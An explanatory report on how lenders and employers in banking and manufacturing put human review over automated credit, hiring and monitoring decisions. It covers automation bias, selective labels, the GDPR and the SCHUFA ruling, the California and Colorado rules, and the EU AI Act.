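# Human review of automated lending and hiring decisions in banking and manufacturing

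## How lenders and employers automate decisions, and where staff can review them

For decades, banks have used statistical scoring to decide on loans. More recently, employers in banking and manufacturing have bought similar software to rank job applicants and to flag employees whose output or conduct falls outside a set range. These programs turn facts about a person into a score, such as the predicted chance that a borrower will repay or how closely a CV matches a job description. The lender or employer then picks a cut-off, the score at which it starts to treat cases differently.

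Human review means that a staff member examines an individual case that software has scored, ranked or decided. If nobody looks at the case before the decision takes effect, the decision is fully automated. Most arrangements fall between full automation and a careful reading of every file.

Banks and manufacturers have much in common as employers. A bank and a car maker can buy the same applicant-ranking product, and both measure their staff, though the bank is more likely to time calls and the car maker to count parts. Their lending differs more. Lending to the public is a bank's main business, and it makes these decisions in bulk. Manufacturers lend in two ways. Large car makers own finance companies that lend to car buyers and work much as banks do. Manufacturers also supply goods to other businesses on credit, with perhaps 60 days to pay. The score for these customers is based on their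 accounts and payment record, and the manufacturer's own sales team wants the order to go through.

### The three processes

Suppose someone applies for a £5,000 loan on a bank's website. The form asks about income, work and housing costs. The bank adds its own records and a file from a credit reference agency, a company that collects records of people's debts and repayments. Sometimes it also adds current-account transactions, which British banks share with the customer's consent through a system called open banking. Fair4All Finance's *RM04 Lending Policy Credit Risk* (2024), a British guide for lenders, covers all four sources and treats scoring as one type of lending rule, alongside fixed rules and expert judgement. A fixed rule might exclude anyone under 18, whatever their score.

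The software then computes the score and compares it with two cut-offs. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the bank might approve everyone above 650 and refuse everyone below 550. An application in between becomes a referral and goes to an underwriter, an employee who reads the file, perhaps asks for payslips, and decides. This middle band can contain few applications. According to *50,000 Monthly Accounts with Automated Credit Approvals*, FICO's advertisement for its decision software, GXS Bank processes 90% of applications with no manual step and Trust Bank 80%. Vendors choose which customers to showcase, so these figures are probably higher than is typical.

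A refused applicant may learn very little about why. In one British complaint, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5705998*, HSBC told a customer that it had declined the application because of credit scoring. The ombudsman, who settles disputes between customers and financial firms, had no power to make the bank disclose the specific information behind that reason.

Hiring starts with a similar filter. A factory advertises for a maintenance technician and receives 400 applications. Applicants first answer screening questions about work permits, licences and willingness to work nights, and a wrong answer can end the application immediately. Software compares the remaining CVs with the job description and ranks them. A recruiter reads from the top of the ranking, draws up a shortlist and arranges interviews, and then a manager makes an offer.

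If 300 applicants pass the screening questions and the recruiter reads only the first 40 CVs on the ranked list, the other 260 are in effect rejected, although the software has refused none of them. A CV's rank also depends on who else applies, so the same CV can be 30th one month and 90th the next, whereas a loan applicant with a score of 660 passes regardless of the other applicants. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,832 job seekers by Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software. Respondents would accept interviews run by AI only with human review and clear rules.

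Once a person is hired, monitoring software records units per hour, idle time, call length or log-ins, compares them with a target, and flags an employee who misses it for long enough. A supervisor receives the flag and can ignore it, talk to the employee or issue a warning. Repeated warnings can lead to a hearing and dismissal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, a study by Green, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes warehouse devices that score workers and send them picking targets continuously. It also names banking among the industries adopting software for real-time performance reviews.

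Green and colleagues point out that such systems cannot account for circumstances that nobody has entered as data. A technician whose machine was broken for two days can look exactly like one who did no work in the data. The supervisor can walk over and ask the technician what happened, which is an advantage over the underwriter and the recruiter, who may never meet the applicant.

### Where a person can enter

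People can check these processes at four points.

| Point of review | Consumer loan | Job application | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the decision | An underwriter reads each application | A recruiter reads each CV | A manager investigates each flag before any warning |
| Referred cases only | An underwriter decides cases between the cut-offs | A recruiter reads borderline or incomplete applications | A manager sees only flags that could lead to dismissal |
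| On request, afterwards | A refused applicant appeals | A rejected applicant asks for another look | An employee contests a warning or dismissal |
| The system as a whole | Analysts compare predicted with actual defaults | Analysts compare selection rates between groups | Analysts count how many flags prove unfounded |

The point at which staff review decisions determines which mistakes they can catch. Referral lets them catch mistakes in borderline cases, but not when a wrong score falls well outside the referral band. For example, if a credit reference agency has attached a stranger's unpaid debts to an applicant's file, the applicant may score 300, far below the band, and no underwriter will see the application.

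Review on request can catch that mistake if the applicant suspects it and asks for a review. It is less useful against wrong approvals, because an applicant who gets the loan has little reason to question the decision at the time. Some borrowers later complain that the lender should have refused them a loan they could not afford, but by then the lender has already paid out the money.

In checks of the whole system, an analyst looks at totals rather than individual cases, so these checks are not human review in the strict sense. They can find problems that a reader of single files would miss, such as a ranking tool that places women below men with the same experience, but they do not by themselves get anyone's application reopened. A lender can combine several of these review points, and many disputes about whether a process has "a human in the loop" arise because people have different points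 in mind.

### How review fails

The simplest failure is nominal review, in which a person formally approves the output without examining the case. The schedule often makes this inevitable. A recruiter who has one hour to confirm 400 rejections has nine seconds for each. A reviewer may also lack the information behind the score, or the authority to change the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as primarily a problem of organisational design, and only secondarily of screen design. That fits these cases, since a better display would not give the recruiter more time. Nominal review can also have legal consequences, because under some laws it matters whether a person was really involved.

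Reviewers who do examine a decision are still subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Some early evidence comes from a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. People on flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the bias to users overlooking the signs of an error or believing the system's judgement is better than their own. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and whether the user has to answer for the result.

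Better software does not cure automation bias and may make it worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of American military cadets with the general public, quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly very accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for lenders because an underwriter who has watched a model get the last 200 cases right has good reason to trust it on the next one.

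The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice even when it is right. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes users who prefer their own, often worse, intuition even after seeing evidence that the algorithm performs better. The review also describes the risk of automation bias in hiring, where a reviewer who defers to a tool that is biased against minorities may pass the bias on or even add to it. Training staff to distrust the tool could reduce automation bias but lead to algorithm aversion.

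### Measuring what a reviewer adds

A reviewer overrules the software by deciding against its output (banks call this an override). Some overrulings correct a wrong decision and others spoil a right one. The reviewer's effect is the difference:

effect = wrong decisions corrected − right decisions spoiled

Suppose an automated system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer overrules 60, of which 40 were wrong and 20 were right. This corrects 40 errors and introduces 20 new ones, so the total falls from 100 to 80.

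The overruling rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%, but it does not measure how many of the overruled decisions were wrong. If a colleague also overrules 60 decisions but only 20 of them were wrong, the rate is still 6%, and the errors rise to 120. Overruling 60 cases at random would correct about 6 wrong decisions, reverse about 54 right ones and leave about 148 errors. A very low rate is just as hard to interpret, because it could result from nominal review, automation bias, or a good model that leaves little to correct.

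When a decision has only two possible outcomes, review reduces errors only if more than half of the decisions the reviewer overrules were wrong. In the example, one decision in ten is wrong, so the reviewer has to be more than five times as accurate in choosing which decisions to overrule as someone choosing at random. If the model improves until only 2% of its decisions are wrong, the reviewer has to be more than twenty-five times as accurate. By this measure, review becomes harder to justify as the model improves, unless the reviewer has information the model lacks.

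When the software refers a case to staff, there is no software decision to overrule, so their decision should be compared with what a single cut-off (600, say) would have produced. Some errors also cost more than others. Suppose a bank loses £1,000 when a loan defaults and £200 in profit when it refuses a good loan. A cautious underwriter turns 40 approvals into refusals, and 10 of those loans would have defaulted. By the count above, the underwriter did badly, correcting 10 decisions and spoiling 30. The bank still gains £10,000 − £6,000 = £4,000, but 30 people who would have repaid go without a loan, so whether the underwriter improved the decisions depends on whose losses are counted.

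### The outcomes nobody sees

These calculations assume that somebody knows which 100 decisions were wrong. A bank eventually learns which approvals were mistakes, because it sees whether borrowers repay, but it never learns this about refusals. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the problem for both lending and hiring: a lender can't observe repayment on a loan it didn't make, and an employer can't assess the performance of someone it didn't hire. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

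Lenders see repayment records only for the loans they make, which distorts the evidence about reviewers in one direction. If an underwriter overturns a refusal, the loan is made and any mistake shows up in the accounts. But if the underwriter overturns an approval or lets a refusal stand, the lender can't see whether the applicant would have repaid. An over-cautious reviewer will therefore tend to have a better record than a generous one of equal skill.

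*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit models that developers test only on approved applicants. These tests systematically misstate the models' accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains why it is risky to fill the gap by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with the same data. The person who decided may have seen information that never entered the record. For example, an underwriter might have approved a low-scoring applicant because of a letter confirming a new job. The bank can't learn much from that borrower's good record about low scorers without a letter.

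*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* uses differences between reviewers to learn about refused applicants. An applicant refused by a strict underwriter might have got the loan from a lenient one. If cases are assigned to the two more or less by chance, the extra borrowers whom the lenient underwriter accepts show how some of the strict one's refusals would have turned out. The method gives no direct evidence about applicants whom everybody refuses. A bank could learn about them by lending to a random sample below the cut-off, though some of those loans would go bad.

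Monitoring is a partial exception, because a manager can often check whether a flag was accurate, for instance by looking up whether the machine was down that day. But the manager can't know whether a dismissed employee would have improved, just as a lender can't know whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

### How common the tools are

The most detailed survey evidence on AI in these two industries together dates from early 2022, when the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in finance and manufacturing across seven countries in Europe and North America. Green and colleagues report that about 7% of the workers in manufacturing and 6% in finance said AI managed them. That may be an undercount, since workers do not always know when a manager is acting on a software recommendation. Firms most often used AI for data analysis and fraud detection in finance, and for production and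 maintenance in manufacturing. Green and colleagues add, based on earlier research, that managers can usually review and overrule automatic evaluations. The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with over 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries, and extended them to more sectors.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of British financial firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that 55% of the uses in that survey involved some automated decision-making, and that firms classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous. The next survey is under way, with results expected by the end of 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). Worldwide, four in five financial firms now deploy AI, but most uses are back-office work such as software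 engineering, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*. A bank that uses AI may therefore not have changed how it lends.

Estimates of how many employers use AI to hire are high and hard to compare. Mallett (2025), in *Study*, reported research by Ipsos and Google in which half of human-resources executives used AI to hire. O'Bannon (2026), in *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*, put the figure at 87%. Neither gives a separate rate for banks or manufacturers. Estimates of AI use for any function also vary. The US Census Bureau's survey, summarised by Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*, found that only about 18% of businesses used AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and put the figure at 69%. Much of the spread probably comes from who answers. For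 example, a census counts a firm with four employees as a business, but such a firm has little use for software that ranks applicants.

Surveys about AI also miss older and simpler tools. A traditional credit scorecard adds up points for income and payment history. Respondents may not think of it as AI, even though it can refuse a loan without human review. Such surveys can miss disciplinary software too. An OECD survey of managers, covered by Stan (2026) in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, found that 67% of US firms and 4% of European firms use software to sanction workers, and most of those tools are not AI.

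## When the law counts a decision as automated

Several laws give people rights against automated decisions, but a company can sometimes avoid those laws by having an employee approve what the software decides. Suppose a bank's software refuses every applicant who scores below 550. If the refusal letters go out without review, the decisions are fully automated. If an employee first clicks "confirm" on each case, the same applicants are refused, but the bank can now argue that a person decided.

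Whether a decision reviewed by a person counts as automated depends on how the law defines automation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. California's rules apply when software substantially replaces human decision-making, and Colorado's apply when it "materially influences" a decision. Legislators have to decide how much human review, if any, should exempt a decision. If one click is enough, companies will pay people just to click, but if no amount of review is enough, companies gain no legal benefit from reviewing carefully.

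### The GDPR and the word "solely"

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention as examples.

Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

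Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no minimum rate of overruling. In 2025, the UK Parliament put a similar idea into statute, defining a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement".

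### The SCHUFA case

The guidelines deal with a company that both scores people and makes decisions about them. In consumer lending, however, a credit agency often calculates the score and a bank uses it. The leading case on that arrangement is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business customers made the actual decisions. In October 2018 she complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who refused in June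 2020 to order SCHUFA to do more. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which in 2021 asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court split Article 22(1) into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

On the first condition, the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The second was clearly met because SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' factual finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though the refusal came from the bank. The Court concluded that where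 the lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

The Court applied "solely" to the calculation of the score, in which no human took part. It considered how closely the bank followed the score only under the third condition, the size of the effect. An underwriter who reviews the file later therefore doesn't change whether the score was solely automated, and can take it outside Article 22 only by relying on it less.

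The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no right to learn the logic behind the score from SCHUFA. The bank might owe her that explanation, but it generally wouldn't have the information. The Court described this as a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

Credit scoring can still be legal, but an agency whose customers rely heavily on its scores needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court considered the exception for national law. German law regulates the use of scores, but the court doubted that it authorised an agency to create them. The Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

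The Court set no figure for how "strongly" a lender must rely on an agency's score. A lender that refuses almost all low-scoring applicants clearly relies on it enough. A lender that treats the score as one of ten inputs, and often lends to people with poor ones, has a much better argument that it does not. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores. The gap that worried the Court does not arise there, because the same company holds the information and sends the refusal. Such a bank could argue that only its final decision counts and that its underwriters are meaningfully involved in it. If that argument holds, a bank with its own model could avoid Article 22 more easily than a bank that buys the same score from an agency, which would be an odd result.

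In 2025, Austria's data protection authority issued an order against a second credit agency, KSV1870, which scores consumers in Austria. The Court's interpretation binds the authorities of every member state, so an agency whose customers follow its scores closely can no longer answer a complaint just by saying that the lender made the decision.

The European Commission proposed a new wording for Article 22 in November 2025. The present text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions, while the proposed text lists the same three situations as ones in which companies may make such decisions. The main change is to the contract exception. A lender that relies on it today has to explain why automation is necessary when an underwriter could have read the file. Under the proposal, the exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision.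 The word "solely" would remain, so the same decisions would count as automated, but companies could justify them more easily.

This is still a proposal, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to approve it. It is separate from the July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, which did not change Article 22.

### California: replacing the human

California's privacy agency wrote its test into regulations under the state's consumer privacy law, and businesses have to follow them from 1 January 2027. The regulations apply to automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that software substantially replaces people when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without "human involvement". That term has a definition in three parts, and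 the reviewer has to meet all of them:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output.
- The reviewer analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who doesn't know whether a match score of 72 is good or bad fails the first part. An underwriter who looks only at the score fails the second. A supervisor who must issue a warning whenever the monitoring software flags someone fails the third.

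A business that meets all three parts of the test falls entirely outside the ADMT rules, and this is where California departs from the SCHUFA ruling. Suppose a trained underwriter reads every file and agrees with the agency's score in 98% of cases. In the EU, that rate of agreement could help show that the bank draws strongly on the score. In California it doesn't matter, because the test concerns what the reviewer does.

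The Californian approach gives companies a reason to pay for real review and specifies fairly precisely what that review must involve. The definition can exclude nominal review, but it can't do much about automation bias, because a reviewer who understands the tool, reads the file and has the authority to decide can still defer to a wrong recommendation.

According to the National Law Review, California's definition covers even basic rule-based technology, such as credit scoring, when it influences important financial outcomes without real human review. A spreadsheet can also count if it replaces a human decision. An earlier draft of the definition gave the example of a spreadsheet analysis that decides who gets promoted. The definition therefore covers the old scorecards that surveys of AI use tend to miss.

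California's regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or the processing of data on 100,000 consumers or households a year. The underlying privacy law also exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy statute. This includes much of what a consumer tells a bank when applying for a loan, so for banks, California's test probably matters more in hiring than in lending.

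### Colorado: influencing the human

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is due to apply from 1 January 2027 and covers lending and employment, among other fields. It has no size threshold, so it also covers small lenders and factories.

The law applies when an output "materially influences" a decision about a person. The output must both be a "non-*de minimis* factor", meaning one large enough to matter, and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people or recommending a result. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count, and neither do tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to read.

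Under this test, the law can still apply when a reviewer carefully makes the final decision, because coverage depends on how much the software contributed. The statute defines "meaningful human review" for a different purpose, the reconsideration that people can request after an adverse decision.

Outsiders can rarely see how much a score influenced someone's judgement. The legislature let the attorney general address this through rules, including presumptions. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible standards. Under the first, an output was *de minimis* only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it could be material even when other factors mattered more. Under the second, an output was *de minimis* if it wasn't a substantial factor, for example because independent information played a significantly larger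 role.

Under both drafts, the state would presume material influence if a score or ranking concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen the data, and it was consistent with the outcome. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence. Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, judged that companies could more easily stay outside the law under the second standard.

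Lenders wanted the second standard too. AFSA (2026), a trade association for American consumer lenders, argued that the first would make nearly every model output in a credit process material, even when independent factors drove the decision. The lenders may well be right about how much the first standard would have covered. But that may not count against it, since a lender that scores every applicant presumably does so because the score affects who gets a loan.

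The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter's account of the rules, quotes the new presumption. Under it, the state assumes that a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person mattered to the decision if the employer or lender using the tool looked at it before or while deciding.

The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Staney lists five kinds:

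- **Other information.** The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information besides the output.
- **Time.** They had the time "reasonably necessary" for that review.
- **Authority.** They had the power to carry out their own review and act on it.
- **Expertise.** They understood the subject well enough to judge the information.
- **Disagreement.** The employer "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output".

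Most of this comes from the second of the August standards, with time added. The item on disagreement repeats a phrase from the first standard, where it seemed to refer to the decision in dispute. The wording also allows an employer to read it as covering past cases in which staff went against the tool.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else, the manager cannot rebut the presumption.

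### The arguments over Colorado's presumption

Business groups objected to the presumption throughout the drafting. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, which still required the output to be consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw argued that this requirement "conflates correlation with causation", because a trained reviewer who reaches the same answer as the software on independent grounds would also trigger the presumption.

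The arithmetic supports Crenshaw here. Suppose a reviewer and a model each get 90% of yes-or-no decisions right and make their mistakes independently. Both will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they will agree in 82% of cases without the model influencing the reviewer. Agreement in a single case is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer relied on the score. The same caution applies to the finding in SCHUFA, although there a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, which would be hard to explain if the banks had ignored it.

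The presumption only decides who has to bring the evidence. No one but the employer knows how long the recruiter spent on a file and what else was in it, and a rejected applicant has no way to find out. Crenshaw also warned that the presumption would weaken the incentive to review at all, but an employer can rebut it by reviewing carefully and keeping a record. The extra cost is mostly record-keeping, which could still be considerable for a company that makes thousands of decisions a month.

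The adopted rules may have addressed the Chamber's comments in a way it didn't want. In the text that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on the decision-maker having had the score in front of them, and it applies in the hiring example for the same reason. If the rules no longer require the outcome to be consistent with the score, they no longer treat agreement as a sign of influence, but the presumption covers more decisions.

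Crenshaw also asked the state to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria chosen by people, such as if-then cut-offs, on the grounds that they exercise no discretion of their own. A minimum age of 18 and a minimum score of 550 are both if-then cut-offs, but a model produces the score, while the age rule involves no prediction. An exemption that failed to distinguish between them could release most automated lending from the law.

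CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, objected that Colorado's "non-de minimis factor" is a much lower threshold than California's "replace or substantially replace", and warned that companies working in several states would face conflicting requirements.

In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (July 2026), three consumer groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, supported the statutory definition of material influence. But they asked the state to make clear that a human "rubber stamp" at the end of a process doesn't exempt a decision. They also wanted general-purpose chatbots covered when someone uses one to produce a score. Under that proposal, the law would cover a recruiter who asks ChatGPT to mark a CV out of ten, but not one who asks it to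 summarise the CV. At the October hearing, EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility.

The adopted presumption gives the groups much of what they wanted on rubber-stamp reviews, but its list of rebuttal evidence has a weakness that neither side discussed at length. Time, authority and expertise show that a reviewer could have disagreed with the software, but not that the reviewer formed an independent view. Someone who sees the score before reading the file may interpret the file in light of the score. The stricter August draft listed better evidence, which was that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before the output became available. This rules out automation bias in the recorded judgement, and collecting the evidence takes little more than changing the order of two screens.

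Reviewers' disagreement with the tool is the most direct evidence on the list, but it is also the easiest to fake. An employer with an accurate tool may have few real disagreements to show. Overruling a few decisions just to create a record would, like overruling at random, mostly turn correct decisions into wrong ones.

For now the rules have little force. Staney notes that they are adopted but not yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that companies have 60 days to correct a violation. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether the tool discriminates.

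### The EU AI Act: oversight as a duty

Under the GDPR and the laws in California and Colorado, people's role in a decision helps determine whether the law applies. The EU's AI Act instead classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk and then requires human oversight of them.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. It also includes AI that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, informs decisions on promotion or dismissal, or monitors employees' performance. A bank's credit model, a car maker's applicant-ranking tool and a factory's monitoring software can therefore all fall under the same rules, if they meet the Act's definition of AI.

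Systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions, which is close to Colorado's phrase. But a system on the list always remains high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. A tool that scores individual applicants does this, so its provider can't claim the exemption on the ground that a recruiter makes the final decision.

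Article 14 covers the system's design and applies mainly to the company that develops it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the lender or employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

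Neither article requires a person to examine every loan or job application. A bank could automate its refusals and still comply, so long as competent staff monitor the system and can step in. Article 22 of the GDPR governs whether the bank may send those refusals without individual review, while the AI Act addresses the quality of oversight. A recruiter who has nine seconds per rejection has the formal power to disregard the ranking, but the employer would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support.

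These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for these uses to 2 December 2027. Some press reports wrongly state that they started on the original date. The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

### One hiring decision under three tests

Suppose a factory is hiring a maintenance technician. Software ranks the 300 applicants who passed the screening questions. The recruiter looks at the ranked list, spends 30 seconds on the top file and picks that person. The other 299 applicants receive rejections.

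Under the GDPR, the factory would argue that the recruiter chose, so the decision wasn't based solely on automated processing. That argument is weak when applied to the 299 applicants whose files nobody opened. The recruiter added nothing to the result by picking whoever the software ranked first, and the data protection authorities' guidelines treat such a decision as solely automated. The applicants could also use the Court of Justice's reasoning in SCHUFA to argue that the ranking itself was the decision. This might succeed because the factory relied on the ranking about as heavily as it could. However, the court was ruling on credit agencies, and it is uncertain whether its reasoning extends to a ranking of job applicants.

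If Article 22 does apply, the factory needs an exception. It could argue that automation was necessary for entering into an employment contract, but a person could read 300 CVs in 20 hours, at four minutes each. The Commission's proposed amendment would remove that objection.

In California, the recruiter may well understand the scores and have the authority to choose someone else, but the review fails the second part of the test. This part requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information, and the recruiter spent 30 seconds on one person's file and never opened the other 299. The regulations set no minimum time, so the factory could try to defend the 30 seconds, but it can't defend the unopened files. The tool has in effect replaced the recruiter, and the rules apply if the factory is large enough.

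Colorado's rule is the easiest to apply. The recruiter saw the ranking, so the presumption applies. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's reading of the August draft, concluded that hiring from the top of a ranked list would trigger it. The factory has almost nothing to rebut the presumption with, because thirty seconds is less than the time reasonably necessary to assess a technician and the choice matched the software's first recommendation.

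The tests give different results when the recruiter reviews applications more carefully. Suppose the recruiter reads the first 40 CVs for five minutes each, writes down reasons, and hires the person ranked seventh. For those 40 applicants, the decision is probably no longer solely automated under the GDPR, although the ranking still helped to select them. In California, the factory would meet the definition of human involvement, and the rules would no longer apply. In Colorado, it would still have to rebut the presumption, but its evidence would now include notes, three hours and twenty minutes of reading time, and a choice that departed from the ranking.

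The remaining 260 applicants are no better off, because nobody read their CVs. The factory's evidence of careful review concerns other people's applications, so under all three tests it does not show human review of these 260.

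## Which loan applications reach a person

The laws described above rarely require anyone to read a loan application before the lender decides. Whether an application reaches an underwriter depends mostly on the lender's cut-offs and on how the cost of a review compares with the profit on the loan.

### Setting the cut-offs

A lender starts from its past loans. It groups them by the borrower's score at the time of application and counts how many in each group defaulted. It then compares the profit on a good loan, V, with the loss on a bad one, L. If q is the chance of default, approving an application pays when

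(1 − q)·V > q·L

which is true whenever q is below V/(V + L). Take a small loan that earns £300 if the borrower repays and loses £2,000 if the borrower defaults. The limit is 300/2,300, or about 13%. If past borrowers with a score of 600 defaulted 13% of the time, 600 is the right single cut-off for this lender.

With a cut-off chosen this way, the lender refuses many people who would have repaid. Four in five applicants with a 20% chance of default would have repaid, but the lender refuses them all because one default wipes out the profit on almost seven good loans. The model is working as intended, but it can't distinguish the applicants in this group who would repay from those who would default. An underwriter with more information might be able to.

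On the same figures, an underwriter's time is worth most near the cut-off. A reviewer who always knew who would repay would add an average of (1 − q)·V for each refused applicant and q·L for each approved one. Both come to about £261 at the cut-off, compared with £40 for an approved applicant with a 2% chance of default and £30 for a refused applicant with a 90% chance. Real reviewers capture only part of this gain, and an hour of their time costs the same wherever the lender spends it. Lenders therefore send them applications from the middle of the range, such as the band from 550 to 650 in the earlier example.

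Staffing also limits how wide the band can be. If a bank receives 10,000 applications a month and 15% fall in the band, reviewing them at half an hour each takes 750 hours, which is the work of about five full-time underwriters. If an advertising campaign doubles the number of applications, the bank has to hire about five more underwriters, let applicants wait, or narrow the band.

Lenders also have rules that refer some applications to a person for reasons unrelated to the score, such as a stated income that the payslips don't support or a credit history of only a few months. These rules can catch a doubtful application with a high score. They help an applicant with a low score only if the lender applies them before refusing the application, and many applicants with errors in their files will not trigger any of them.

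### What an underwriter can change

The underwriter who opens a referral usually sees the application form, the credit file, the score and some indication of what lowered it. If an entry is wrong, the underwriter can correct it and run the software again, so the software still makes the decision. If the data are right but incomplete, the underwriter can decide against the score or offer something different, such as a smaller loan.

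Banks call it a low-side override when an underwriter approves an applicant below the cut-off, perhaps after learning that a run of missed payments came from an illness that is now over. In a high-side override, the underwriter refuses an applicant above the cut-off, perhaps because a payslip looks altered. Lenders often make low-side overrides harder, for example by letting a junior underwriter refuse alone but requiring a manager's signature to approve. This suits the lender, which finds out only about its mistaken approvals, but it makes mistaken refusals harder for staff to correct.

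### American mortgages

Most lenders keep their referral rules private. American mortgages are an exception because many lenders sell them to Fannie Mae, a government-backed company, or insure them with the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), and both publish detailed rules.

Fannie Mae offers lenders a program called Desktop Underwriter (DU), which assesses the risk that a borrower will fall seriously behind. If the risk is acceptable, DU returns an "Approve" recommendation. If not, it returns "Refer with Caution". Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) sets out what the lender should do next:

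- check that the income, assets and debts in the file are accurate and complete
- look for relevant information that DU didn't have
- correct the application and resubmit it
- check the credit report for errors
- find out whether extenuating circumstances explain any serious problems in the borrower's history

Most of this work concerns the data entered into Desktop Underwriter (DU), Fannie Mae's automated underwriting software. If a borrower's income was entered incorrectly, the lender can correct it and resubmit the application to get a new recommendation without overruling the software. Resubmission also lets a loan officer who is keen to close the deal adjust figures until DU recommends approval. DU also issues "potential red flags" messages, which alert the lender to details that need checking.

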